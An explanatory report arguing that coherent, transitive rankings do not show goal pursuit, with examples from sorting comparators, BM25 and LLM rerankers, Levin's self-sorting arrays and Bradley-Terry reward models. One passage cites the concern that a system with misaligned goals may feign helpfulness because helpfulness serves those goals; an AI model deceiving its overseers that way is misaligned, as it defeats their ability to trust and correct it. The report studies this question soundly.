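# Transitive rankers without goals: what coherent preferences do and do not show about agency

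## What a coherent ranking is and what goal pursuit adds

Economists, decision theorists and moral philosophers usually ask that preferences be coherent. At its simplest, this means that a person can compare any two options and that the comparisons never run in a circle. People with coherent preferences usually also want things and act to get them, but something can have coherent preferences without wanting anything.

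A council has four proposals for an empty plot of land: a park, a library, a clinic and a car park. Ana, who lives across the street, ranks the park first, the library and the clinic tied for second, and the car park last. She goes to council meetings, writes to the local paper, and starts raising money when the park's sponsor pulls out. A short program on her laptop stores the same ranking. Given two proposals, it prints the higher one, or the word "tie". Ana and the program would give the same answer to every comparison. But the program does nothing between queries, and it would print the same answers even if the council paved the plot.

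### Completeness, transitivity and cycles

Ana and the program share a preference relation, which is the set of all pairwise verdicts of the form "x ranks at least as high as y", whatever produces them. If x ranks at least as high as y but not vice versa, x ranks strictly higher. If each ranks at least as high as the other, they tie.

A preference relation can express grades of any property that has the right formal structure, such as the height of mountains. The logic is the same even when nobody's wishes are involved. The name is therefore a little misleading, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference in the ordinary sense as an agent's subjective comparison.

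A preference relation is complete if, for every pair of options, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x also ranks at least as high as z. A cycle is a violation of transitivity in which x ranks above y, y above z, and z above x. Coherence here means only completeness and transitivity.

People have trouble with both properties. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which leaves that pair unranked. People's preferences can also form cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. To her eye, box 1 differs from box 2 only in having a nicer red ball, box 2 from box 3 only in having a nicer green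 one, and box 3 from box 1 only in having a nicer blue one. So she prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Economists often call such a buyer irrational, partly because a dealer could charge her a little for each swap around the cycle, but she certainly wants ornaments. Ana's program only looks up positions in a file, so it can never produce such a cycle.

### A utility function by counting

A utility function gives each option a number so that a higher number means a higher rank. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is coherent. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* constructs one by giving each option the number of options ranked no higher than it, including itself.

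| Option | Ranks at least as high as | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Park | park, library, clinic, car park | 4 |
| Library | library, clinic, car park | 3 |
| Clinic | library, clinic, car park | 3 |
| Car park | car park | 1 |

This always works when the ranking is complete and transitive. If x ranks at least as high as y, then by transitivity x also ranks at least as high as everything on y's list, so x's count is at least as large as y's. If x does not rank at least as high as y, then by completeness y ranks strictly above x. By transitivity, y's list then includes everything on x's list. It also includes y itself, which x's list lacks, so y's count is larger. The method fails for a cycle of three options. Each option ranks at least as high as itself and one other, so all three score 2 and tie, even though every pair had a strict winner.

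The converse also holds. If we assign numbers to the options, even at random, and rank the options by number, the ranking will be complete and transitive because the usual ordering of numbers is. So a system that gives each option one fixed score and compares the scores cannot produce a cycle.

These numbers show only order. If we cube them, the park gets 64, the library and clinic 27, and the car park 1, and every verdict stays the same. So the gap of 2 between the library and the car park does not mean that Ana cares twice as much about that comparison as about the one between the park and the library. To measure strength of preference, decision theorists use further verdicts, typically about gambles between outcomes. The word "utility" comes from an older economics that explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them. In 1909 the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody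 could measure such pleasure accurately and that social scientists should settle for order. In the modern sense, Ana's program and the mountains both have utility functions.

### How often chance produces a cycle

A coherent ranking of three options can easily come about by accident. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, go through the possibilities when ties are not allowed. Three pairs with two possible verdicts each give eight patterns. Six are rankings, in which one option wins twice, another wins once and the last never wins. The other two are cycles, in which every option wins once. A respondent who flips a fair coin for each pair produces all eight patterns equally often, and so ranks three quarters of triples coherently and produces a cycle in the rest.

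Coin flips are much less likely to produce a coherent ranking when the list is longer. Ten options make 45 pairs and 120 triples. If a coin decides each pair, 30 triples will be cyclic on average, and the chance of getting none is about one in ten million. Kendall and Smith proposed in 1940 to grade a judge by a coefficient of consistency, which is one minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to language models. Ten options allow at most 40 cyclic triples, so even a judge trying to be inconsistent can't do much worse than a coin. As the list grows, the largest possible share of cyclic triples falls towards one quarter, which is the coin's average rate.

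When a system gives coherent verdicts over a long list, something must explain the coherence, but the explanation can be very simple. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that shuffles the options at random and then reports every pairwise verdict according to the shuffled order. Because every verdict comes from a single ordered list, the method never produces a cycle, however long the list is. But its next run gives an unrelated ranking. Measuring cycles within one run cannot detect this, so one has to compare separate runs to find out that the method has no stable ranking.

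### Verdicts, dispositions and motives

People use "preference" for at least three things. A verdict is an output that puts one option above another. A disposition to choose is a tendency to take one option and leave the other when both are actually available. A motive is a preference that leads a system to act to bring about the preferred outcome.

Ana has all three for the plot, but her program only gives verdicts. People sometimes have only verdicts too. Anyone can prefer winning the first prize in a lottery to winning the second, even though no one gets to choose between them.

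Now suppose the program is connected to the council's works department, so that builders start on whichever proposal it prints. The program now has a disposition to choose, because when it is given a park and a car park to compare, the builders build a park. Then suppose a clerk mixes up two work orders, so that printing "park" produces a car park and printing "car park" produces a park. The program still prints "park", and the builders build a car park. Ana, once she heard about the mix-up, would ask for a car park in order to get the park she wants.

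Goal pursuit here means producing outputs because of their expected effect on some outcome, so that the outputs would change if those effects changed. The definition follows *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which describes agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way, and builds a formal causal test on that idea. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

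The firm has to learn of the change, just as Ana has to learn about the clerk. If nobody told her, she would go on asking for a park. The definition does not require consciousness, feelings or a coherent ranking. If Ana cared about the park and had no opinion about the other three proposals, she would still be pursuing a goal.

Researchers who study language models run into the same gaps. When a model says which task it would prefer, it gives a verdict. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied dispositions instead, by making twenty models perform the tasks they chose. A model that answers "A" to a question is choosing a letter, and the outcome that letter stands for usually never happens, though some theorists do treat verbal answers as a kind of choice behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) similarly distinguish verdicts from motives. They say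 that pairwise questions establish how a model evaluates outcomes but leave open whether a preferred outcome motivates anything the model produces.

Inferring motives from dispositions is no easier. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible, even for a researcher who favours the simplest explanation. In practice we rule it out using background knowledge about people, and we have much less background knowledge about an unfamiliar machine.

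### Mental states or patterns of choice

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about which of these senses a theory of preference should use. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish behaviourists, who hold that preferences merely redescribe what people do, from mentalists, who hold that preferences are real phenomena behind the behaviour, much as electrons are in physics.

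Behaviourists can draw on a useful theorem. Suppose someone's choices follow a consistency rule: if they are willing to take x when y is available, then whenever they are willing to take y and x is available, they are also willing to take x. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that, over a finite set, such a person chooses exactly as if picking the top option from a coherent ranking. The theorem gives no reason to think that they actually choose this way.

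Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out the two usual objections to behaviourism. The objection from belief is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. Suppose, for example, that Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she mistakes it for avocado cream. Anyone who infers that she likes wasabi will be bad at predicting what she will choose to eat next. The objection from causality is that if a preference for the vegetarian dish is only the pattern of choosing it, the preference cannot explain the choice, because nothing causes itself.

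The objection from belief matters a good deal for machines. To infer a motive from a choice, we need some idea of what the chooser expected to happen. Ana's program has no expectations about what its printing will cause, even when the builders are standing by, so we can't infer a motive from its choices.

Many mentalists would deny that the program has preferences. They think preferences are states of mind, which some creatures have, and that we can at most interpret the behaviour of machines, plants and institutions as choice in line with a ranking. Functionalists think a preference is whatever plays the right role, which includes evaluating options and motivating actions, and a machine could in principle have something that does both. A program that only prints verdicts has at best something that evaluates options.

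Coherence alone doesn't establish a goal on any of these views. A behaviourist can say that the program with the builders attached has preferences, but having preferences in that sense implies nothing about goals. On the other two views, preferences do bring motives with them, so a transcript of coherent verdicts isn't enough to prove that a system has preferences. The philosopher Don Ross is more permissive and counts preferences as real whenever attributing them provides explanations and predictions that nothing else does. His view is probably the most favourable to arguing from coherence to goals, but it still gives no reason to attribute preferences to Ana's program, because anyone who has read the file can already predict every word the program will print.

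### The inference from coherence to goals

This report examines the inference that a system has goals because its preferences are coherent. Researchers have drawn this inference, or something close to it, about large language models, the text-generating neural networks behind chatbots. They typically use forced choices, in which the model must pick one of two outcomes, and work out a ranking from its answers over many pairs. From the coherence of such rankings, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) moved towards treating AI systems as "genuinely possessing their own goals and values". *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) likewise takes coherent preferences across many contexts as a possible sign of genuine agency, as opposed to mimicry. It matters whether the inference is right. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness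 in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the concern that a system with misaligned goals may look helpful because helpful behaviour serves those goals, a problem that a system that only ranks outcomes does not pose. Some people also take the preferences of AI systems as grounds for concern about their welfare.

A single coherent ranker without a goal is enough to show that the inference is logically invalid. Ana's program is one, but it is a toy, coherent only because somebody typed in a coherent list. Four rankers in everyday use make better test cases. Sorting functions put the items of a list in order. Search rankers order documents by how well they match a query. Reward models are neural networks that give a piece of text a single score for how much people would prefer it. Opinion polls produce rankings from the answers of thousands of people, none of whom need agree with the result.

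## Sorting functions and search rankers

A sorting function is the easiest of the four rankers to analyze. Programs use one to list emails by date or customers by name. The programmer supplies a comparator, a short piece of code that receives two records and returns "lower", "equal" or "higher". The sort calls the comparator repeatedly and rearranges the records according to the results.

### A merge sort of four records

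Suppose the council's clerk wants the four proposals in order of cost, cheapest first. The file lists the clinic at £5 million, the park at £2 million, the library at £5 million and the car park at £1 million. A merge sort splits the list in half, puts each half in order, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the records at the front of each and taking the cheaper one.

| Comparison | Answer | What the sort does |
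| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with park | higher | Reorders the first half as park, clinic |
| Library with car park | higher | Reorders the second half as car park, library |
| Park with car park | higher | Puts the car park first |
| Park with library | lower | Puts the park second |
| Clinic with library | equal | Puts the clinic third and the library fourth |

The clinic goes ahead of the library only because it came earlier in the file. The programming language Java breaks ties the same way. According to Oracle's source code, Java's sort is a stable mergesort, meaning that tied records keep their original order.

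Four records make six pairs, but the sort made only five comparisons. It never compared the clinic with the car park. It placed the car park below the clinic because the car park ranked below the park and the park ranked below the clinic, an inference that assumes transitivity. On a long list, nearly all of the order comes from this kind of inference. A million records make about 500 billion pairs, but a merge sort needs only about 20 million comparisons.

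So the coherence comes from the comparator, not the sort. The comparator is coherent here because it compares costs, which are numbers.

### The comparator contract

Programming languages require comparators to be transitive because sorts rely on it. Java's documentation, in *Module java.base*, sets three rules for comparators: swapping the two records must reverse the result, the "higher" results must be transitive, and two records that compare as equal must give the same result when compared with any third. OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, adds a note for "the mathematically inclined", which treats the ordering as the set of all pairs (x, y) for which the comparator returns "lower" or "equal". This set is a preference relation, except that it runs from low to high. According to the note, the rules imply that the ordering is total, so the relation is complete and transitive.

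The rule about equality is easy to break by accident. Suppose the clerk treats costs within £1 million of each other as equal. Then a £1 million proposal ties with one at £1.8 million, which ties with one at £2.6 million, but the first is lower than the third. These answers violate transitivity even though each is reasonable on its own.

SEI, a software engineering institute that publishes coding rules, describes adopting Java's comparison interface as a commitment to its contract. Programmers often break that contract. Since version 7, Java's sort has been able to stop with the error "Comparison method violates its general contract!", and a note in OpenJDK's *JDK 8058109* explains which setting restores the old behaviour. But the sort detects a violation only if it encounters a contradiction while merging. In OpenJDK's *JDK 8134576*, a user reports a comparison that always returns "lower",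 even when the two records are swapped. It raises no error on lists of fewer than 32 records, because Java's sort doesn't merge lists that short.

Longer lists can also sort without trouble for a long time. In *ColdFusion*, the programmer Ben Nadel recounts finding a single instance of the error in his logs, from a sort that had run for many months without any issue. According to documentation that Chromium hosts for a bug-finding tool, sorts with a bad comparator can fail "arbitrarily". Java's own library once contained a bad comparator. *Tidbits #2 from JCrete 2022* (2022) describes a test that repeatedly shuffled and sorted a list mixing two of Java's built-in date types. The test failed with the contract error in Java 8 but ran without trouble in Java 17, after the library's developers had changed the code.

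### Sorting rock, paper and scissors

A comparator that ranks paper above rock, scissors above paper, and rock above scissors breaks the contract. A merge sort that puts higher-ranked records first compares the first two records in the file and then merges in the third.

| Order in the file | First comparison | Second comparison | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Paper beats rock | Scissors beats paper | Scissors, paper, rock |
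| Paper, scissors, rock | Scissors beats paper | Rock beats scissors | Rock, scissors, paper |
| Scissors, rock, paper | Rock beats scissors | Paper beats rock | Paper, rock, scissors |

Whichever record comes last in the file is ranked first. The sort stops after two comparisons and skips the third, which would have contradicted its output. Sorting the output again gives a different list, and after three rounds the original order returns. With a transitive comparator, sorting a sorted list changes nothing.

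Each of these outputs is a coherent ranking, because a list cannot contain a cycle. So anyone who sees only the list cannot tell whether the comparisons behind it were coherent. To find out, they would have to see the comparisons, or shuffle the input and sort again.

### How a search ranker scores documents

A search ranker computes the numbers it sorts by. For each document in a collection, it computes features, which are numbers describing how well the document matches a query. Typical features are how often the query's words appear in the document, how rare those words are elsewhere, and how long the document is. The ranker combines the features into one score and sorts the documents by score.

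BM25, a decades-old formula still in wide use, ranks documents with simple arithmetic. Each query word that appears in a document adds to the document's score. Rare words add more than common ones, and each mention adds less in a long document. Each repeat of a word also adds less than the one before. With a common setting, ten mentions of a word in a document of average length add about twice as much as one mention.

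Many newer systems use BM25 only for a first pass and then have a language model reorder the best candidates. *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) divides these reranking methods into three families. Pointwise methods score each document separately. Pairwise methods show the model two documents at a time and ask which fits the query better. Listwise methods show it several at once and ask it to rank them. A common listwise method works through the candidates in overlapping windows of 20, shifting ten places at a time, so that good documents near the bottom can move up.

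A pointwise ranker gives each document one fixed score and compares the scores, so its rankings can't contain a cycle. This is true whatever the score measures, even if it is just the number of commas in the document.

Pairwise rankers have no such guarantee, because they judge each pair separately. Listwise rankers have it only within a single list, because the model orders all the items in that list at once. One list may put A above B, and the next may put B above C and C above A.

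Rankers that compare documents in groups can save a lot of work by assuming transitivity. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with the old puzzle of finding the three fastest of 25 horses when only five can race at a time. Seven races are enough. Five heats put each group of five in order, and a sixth race among the winners finds the fastest horse. Only five others can still be second or third: the next two from the fastest horse's heat, the runner-up in the sixth race and the horse just behind it in its own heat, and the horse that came third in the sixth race. A seventh race among these five determines second and third place. This method assumes that if one horse beats a second and the second beats a third, the first would also beat the third, but language models' judgments of documents don't always follow this pattern.

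### Cycles in language models' rankings

The order in which the model sees the documents can cause cycles. Suppose a model picks whichever document comes first when two are about equally good. It picks A when shown A then B, B when shown B then C, and C when shown C then A. These choices form a cycle even though the model has no consistent preference among the three. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which studied models that judge other models' answers, found that this position bias is a key factor in non-transitivity. Showing every pair in both orders reduced the problem more than randomising the order did, at least for the stronger judges.

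Cycles also arise because documents can be relevant in different ways. A query about a medical treatment may bring up a clear overview, a careful trial and a page of practical advice. A judge may find a different point decisive in each pair, as the buyer did with her three boxes of ornaments. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) gives this explanation for cycles in queries that require reasoning. It also cites findings that intransitivity is more common with smaller models and more subjective tasks. Pokharel and colleagues review earlier work that found more cycles when the options are close in quality.

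Agrawal and colleagues measured how far such cycles spread in practice. They took 43 queries from a standard test collection, with 100 candidate documents for each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rank the documents in small batches. Their program combined the pairwise results from all the batches and grouped documents as tied if they beat each other through some chain of wins, as rock, paper and scissors do. Suppose document a beats all the others, documents b, c and d form a cycle, and all three beat e. The final ranking is then a first, b, c and d tied for second, and e last.

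The 100 documents ended up in 93.7 groups on average with batches of ten and 85.3 with batches of 20, so most documents were alone in their group. If coin flips had decided every pair, all 100 documents would almost certainly have ended up in a single group, so GPT-4.1 was much more coherent than chance. These counts understate the cycles, though, because the program stopped making comparisons once it had settled the top ten, and more comparisons can merge groups but never split them.

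The tied documents also tended to resemble each other. Agrawal and colleagues used BM25 scores as a rough measure of similarity and found that scores varied about 40% less within a tied group than among neighbouring documents that weren't tied. They conclude that cycles mark documents the model can't tell apart. That is probably right for many cycles, but it doesn't explain why larger batches produced more cycles from the same documents. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that models lose track of items in the middle of a long list. If so, some cycles come from the format of the question.

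Rankers with more cycles aren't necessarily worse at search. Agrawal and colleagues scored rankings out of 100, giving most weight to the top results. BM25, which can't produce a cycle, averaged 41.1 over 14 collections. When a language model reordered BM25's candidates by comparing them in pairs, which doesn't guarantee transitivity, the score rose to 57.0.

### What happens to the cycles

A search engine has to show its results in some order, so it has to remove any cycles in the comparisons. A sort removes them without reporting them, as with rock, paper and scissors, and the order then depends on which comparisons the sort happened to make. Comparing every item with one fixed baseline has a similar effect. If the baseline is rock, paper comes first because it beats rock, and scissors comes last because it loses to rock. If the baseline is paper, scissors comes first and rock comes last.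 *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found this problem in rankings of chatbots, where the order depended on which chatbot was the baseline.

The paper's remedy is to compare every chatbot with every other and fit a score to each using the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one option is chosen over the other. A perfect three-way cycle gets three equal scores, which seems fair. Because comparing every pair takes many comparisons, the paper also proposes a tournament that needs fewer, with matches chosen along the way, and gives almost the same ranking.

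A ranking by fitted scores is always coherent, however many cycles the original verdicts contained, so a researcher has to go back to the verdicts to see what was lost in the fitting. Pokharel and colleagues describe how to split pairwise data into three components: one that fits a single overall ranking, one of local cycles among a few options, and one of larger loops that no local correction removes. The ranking is a fair summary if the first component accounts for most of the data; otherwise, its coherence is mostly a product of the fitting.

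### One query and one index

A search ranker's ordering is complete only for one query and one index, the collection of documents the search engine has stored. BM25 scores every document in the index for a given query, so any two can be compared, although most contain none of the query's words and tie at zero. It does not score pages outside the index. When a language model does the final ordering, it usually ranks even fewer documents. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the model received only BM25's top 100 documents for each query.

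A search ranker's scores also don't form a single ranking across queries. If a page about vaccinations scores 12 for one query and a page about parking fines scores 9 for another, the first page doesn't rank above the second in any useful sense. BM25 sums a contribution from each query word, so longer queries tend to produce higher scores.

Even for a fixed query, the order of two documents can depend on the rest of the index. Suppose someone searches for "park dogs". One page mentions parks but not dogs, another mentions dogs but not parks, and the first ranks higher because "park" is the rarer word in the index. If the engine then adds ten thousand pages about parks, "park" becomes the more common word and counts for less, so the second page moves ahead, though neither page has changed. Both rankings are complete and transitive. We could call each of them a preference relation, but it would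 be strange to say that the engine had changed its mind.

### Whether a sort aims at a sorted list

One objection is that a sort seems to have a goal, since it continues until the records are in the right order, whatever order they start in. By some definitions, it does have one. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) counts an end state as a goal if the system can, to some degree, still reach it despite obstacles. Michael Levin, a biologist, studies how bodies reach the right shape. For example, tadpoles with scrambled faces still rearrange themselves into frogs. His group used sorting as a very simple model of this process because both involve getting parts into the right order along a line.

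Normally one sorting program sees the whole list and moves every item. Zhang and colleagues instead made each number in a list of 100 a "cell" that runs its own copy of the rules. In their bubble sort, for example, each cell compares itself with its neighbours and swaps places if they are in the wrong order. In their selection sort, each cell's target is at first the leftmost place, and shifts one place right whenever a smaller number is already there. They also "froze" some cells, which then either couldn't start a swap or couldn't move at all.

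The cells still sorted the list, and when some cells were frozen, the list ended up with fewer errors than under the ordinary versions of the same algorithms. Sometimes the list became less sorted before it improved, which Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification. In one example, a frozen cell blocks the number 3 from third place, so 3 moves into fourth place instead, and the order gets worse until 5 and 6 have swapped.

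They measured this with an index that compares each temporary loss of order with the gain that follows. For bubble sort, the index rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, and they conclude that the algorithm backtracks more when it meets obstacles. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because the index was already well above zero without obstacles and selection sort showed no clear trend. The index also divides gains by losses, so it can rise without more backtracking if the gains are larger.

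The most surprising result came from lists in which cells followed different algorithms. Partway through the sorting, cells with the same algorithm tended to sit next to each other, although nothing in the code lets a cell detect which algorithm its neighbour follows. For a mix of bubble and selection sort, the share of matching neighbours rose from 0.5 at the start to a peak of 0.72. But when Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which both groups followed the same algorithm under different labels, the peak was 0.65. The effect is therefore real but much smaller than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

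Differences in speed between the algorithms are a fairly ordinary explanation for the clustering. Selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as the other two algorithms, so its cells may reach their places early and gather there. Zhang and colleagues tested this by allowing repeated numbers, so that sorting no longer had to separate the clusters. The clusters lasted to the end in the two mixes that included selection sort, but not in the mix of bubble and insertion sort, which work at about the same speed. We would expect this result if differences in speed cause the clustering.

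### Replies to the self-sorting arrays

In *Ep 259* of his podcast ToKCast, Hall (2026) criticised Levin's claims about these algorithms. In the Hacker News post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a listener, vladiim, sets out the main objection. Once each number is programmed to move on its own, Levin is studying a crowd of simple agents rather than the original algorithm, and researchers have known for decades that crowds following simple local rules produce unexpected patterns. This is a good reply to the clustering result, which can't arise when one program runs the whole sort, but not to the backtracking, which Zhang and colleagues also found in the ordinary versions of the algorithms.

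In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin asked the neuroscientist Karl Friston whether the cells might in some sense prefer neighbours with the same algorithm because such neighbours are more predictable, and what status such a preference would have when none of it is in the code. Friston thought one could describe the cells that way by writing down a quantity that the sorted list minimises, such as the squared differences between neighbouring numbers, and saying that the cells try to reduce it. But he compared this with describing planets as attracted to each other. He said that a mechanism acquires a purpose "in conversation, but only in conversation", and that the description plays no part in producing its behaviour.

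Goal pursuit, as defined earlier, requires that a system's outputs would change if their effects changed. Zhang and colleagues write that their cells' rules are "purely open-loop with no feedback", since no step checks whether a move had the desired effect. This is a little too strong, because a bubble-sort cell compares itself with its neighbours again after every move, much as a thermostat keeps measuring the temperature. But if someone rewired the swap command to swap the wrong pair of numbers, the cells would keep issuing swaps by the same rule even if the list never came out sorted, whereas a person sorting cards with such a machine would soon try something else.

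Levin's group would probably reply that agency comes in degrees and that a sort has very little of it. *Mind Everywhere* offers a checklist for such cases, and a sort does quite well on parts of it. It can reach its end state from different starting points, it uses information about the list, and in the frozen-cell experiments it keeps going despite difficulties. But it doesn't learn from the lists it sorts. Zhang and colleagues also argue against underestimating agency, because people who treat a capable system as a dumb machine will predict and control it badly. That seems a fair warning about unfamiliar systems, but it is less relevant to a few lines of code that anyone can read.

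### Wanting the top record to exist

Even if a sort has a goal, that goal doesn't support an argument from coherent preferences. The comparator ranks records, while the sort's supposed goal is an ordered list. A merge sort runs the same way when its comparator has cyclic preferences, as in rock, paper, scissors, so any goal it has doesn't depend on coherent preferences.

A sorting function also does nothing to bring about the item it ranks first. Suppose a hospital program lists patients from most to least ill. Nobody would say that the program wants someone to be gravely ill. When the patient at the top recovers, the program moves her down the list and does nothing to find or create a sicker one. Nor does it pursue sorted lists by every available means. Deleting every record but one would be the quickest way to get a sorted list, but a sort never does that because its instructions only rearrange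 records.

The same is true of a search ranker that scores documents with a fixed word-matching formula. If somebody asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, the ranker puts the best-matching page first. If the owner then deletes that page and the engine updates its index, the ranker puts the next page first. It doesn't try to restore the missing page, write a better one, or create more demand for such pages. Recommenders trained on what users do next are a harder case because their training rewards effects on people.

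## Reward models that score text

Like BM25, a reward model gives each text a single score. It is a neural network that learns to score texts from people's choices between pairs of them, instead of using a hand-written formula. Developers use the scores in place of human judgments, for example to pick the best of several draft answers or to train a chatbot.

### From choices to scores

A labeller sees a prompt, such as a question about getting red wine out of a carpet, and two answers. One recommends blotting the stain with cold water, and the other recommends buying a rug to cover it. The labeller marks the better answer. Developers typically collect tens or hundreds of thousands of such choices.

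The network is usually a language model with a different last step. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers and uses that list to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To make a reward model, developers add a small layer that multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this layer often uses the list the network produces at the end of the answer, after processing the prompt and the whole answer.

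Training uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn two scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' recorded choices more probable. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss, which for each choice is

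loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose the network gives the blotting answer 1.0 and the rug answer 2.0, but the labeller chose blotting. The formula gives that choice a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31. Training then changes the network's weights slightly to raise the blotting answer's score relative to the rug answer's. Once blotting leads by 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The adjustments shrink as the probability rises, because their size depends on the probability the network still gives to the rejected answer. Choices the network already predicts well therefore have little further effect on it.

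The same weights produce every score, so each adjustment to them also changes the scores of other texts. This is how a reward model can score answers that no labeller has seen.

A reward model's scores can't be compared across prompts, much as a search ranker's can't be compared across queries. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt about carpets would leave the training loss unchanged.

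### Why a reward model cannot produce a cycle

A reward model ranks answers completely and transitively, as does any system that compares fixed scores. If r(x) is the score of answer x, then r(x) ≥ r(y) and r(y) ≥ r(z) imply r(x) ≥ r(z).

A reward model with random weights, before it has been trained on any human choices, ranks answers as coherently as a fully trained one. The absence of cycles in a reward model's ranking is therefore not evidence of what the model has learned.

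In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward model captures a group's preferences if, whenever most people prefer one answer to another, it gives the preferred answer the higher score. They proved that, if there are no exact ties, some reward model can do this if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Scores are transitive, so they can't match a cycle. If there is no cycle, we can score each answer by how many others it beats, much as we counted to get Ana's utilities.

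We only need to check for cycles of three answers. In a longer cycle, we can compare the first answer with the third. If the third wins, the first three answers form a cycle. If the first wins, removing the second leaves a shorter cycle, and we can repeat the step until we find a cycle of three.

The Bradley-Terry formula requires leads that add up, as well as the right order. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the formula needs a lead of 1.39 for each pair. A must then lead C by 2.77 and beat it 94% of the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general condition that scores can match the choices exactly only if the leads around every loop of comparisons sum to zero. People's choices rarely meet this condition exactly, so training can only find the closest fit.

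### A coherent ranking from cyclic choices

Suppose labellers compare three answers, A, B and C, and each pair is compared equally often. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these results are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C.

| Pair | Labellers' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
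| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A wins 80% | A wins 57% |
| B and C | B wins 80% | B wins 57% |
| A and C | A wins 40% | A wins 63% |

The fitted order is A, B, C, although most labellers preferred C to A. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* that explains this. When every pair is equally common in the data, Bradley-Terry training orders the options by their average win rate, as does a voting rule called the Borda count. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 40%.

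At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the loss. An answer with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins gets the highest score, even if the predictions for individual pairs are badly wrong.

The order also depends on how often the labellers compared each pair. If they compared A with C three times as often as either of the other pairs, and the percentages stayed the same, all three scores would be equal. With any more comparisons of A and C, the order would reverse to C, B, A.

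Fitting can change the order of the options even when the majority preferences are coherent. In an example adapted from Xing, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, so majorities rank them A, B, C. But the fitted scores put B first, because its average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of failure to follow majorities among the known defects that reward-model training inherits from the Borda count. Xing suggests that such data can arise because labellers have limited attention. A may be far better than C, but if C's flaw is a subtle error in a fluent answer, many labellers will miss it and their choices will look almost random.

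As with the fitted rankings of chatbots, you can't tell from the scores alone that the choices behind them were cyclic, but the loss can give a hint. In the 80/80/60 example, the fitted scores have an average loss of 0.675, barely better than the 0.693 from giving every pair even odds. Predictions that matched each pair's percentages would have a loss of 0.558.

### Where cyclic choices come from

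A group of labellers can produce a cycle even if each of them is coherent. Suppose four labellers rank the answers A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Seven of the ten prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. The fitted order is again A, B, C.

The 80/80/60 pattern is slightly too cyclic to arise this way. A coherent labeller can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so if every labeller is coherent and judges every pair, the three percentages can add up to at most 200. Here they add up to 220, so either some labellers have cyclic preferences or different people judged different pairs.

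Labellers may also apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which one part compares answers by helpfulness and another by harmlessness. The reward model has no input that identifies the standard behind each choice, so it has to combine the standards into one score.

It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. Liu and colleagues proved that if at least three labellers each rank the answers at random, the probability of at least one majority cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The same holds if some answers are moderately more popular than others. But the result would hold even if there were only one cycle among thousands of answers, so it doesn't show that cycles make up much of the data.

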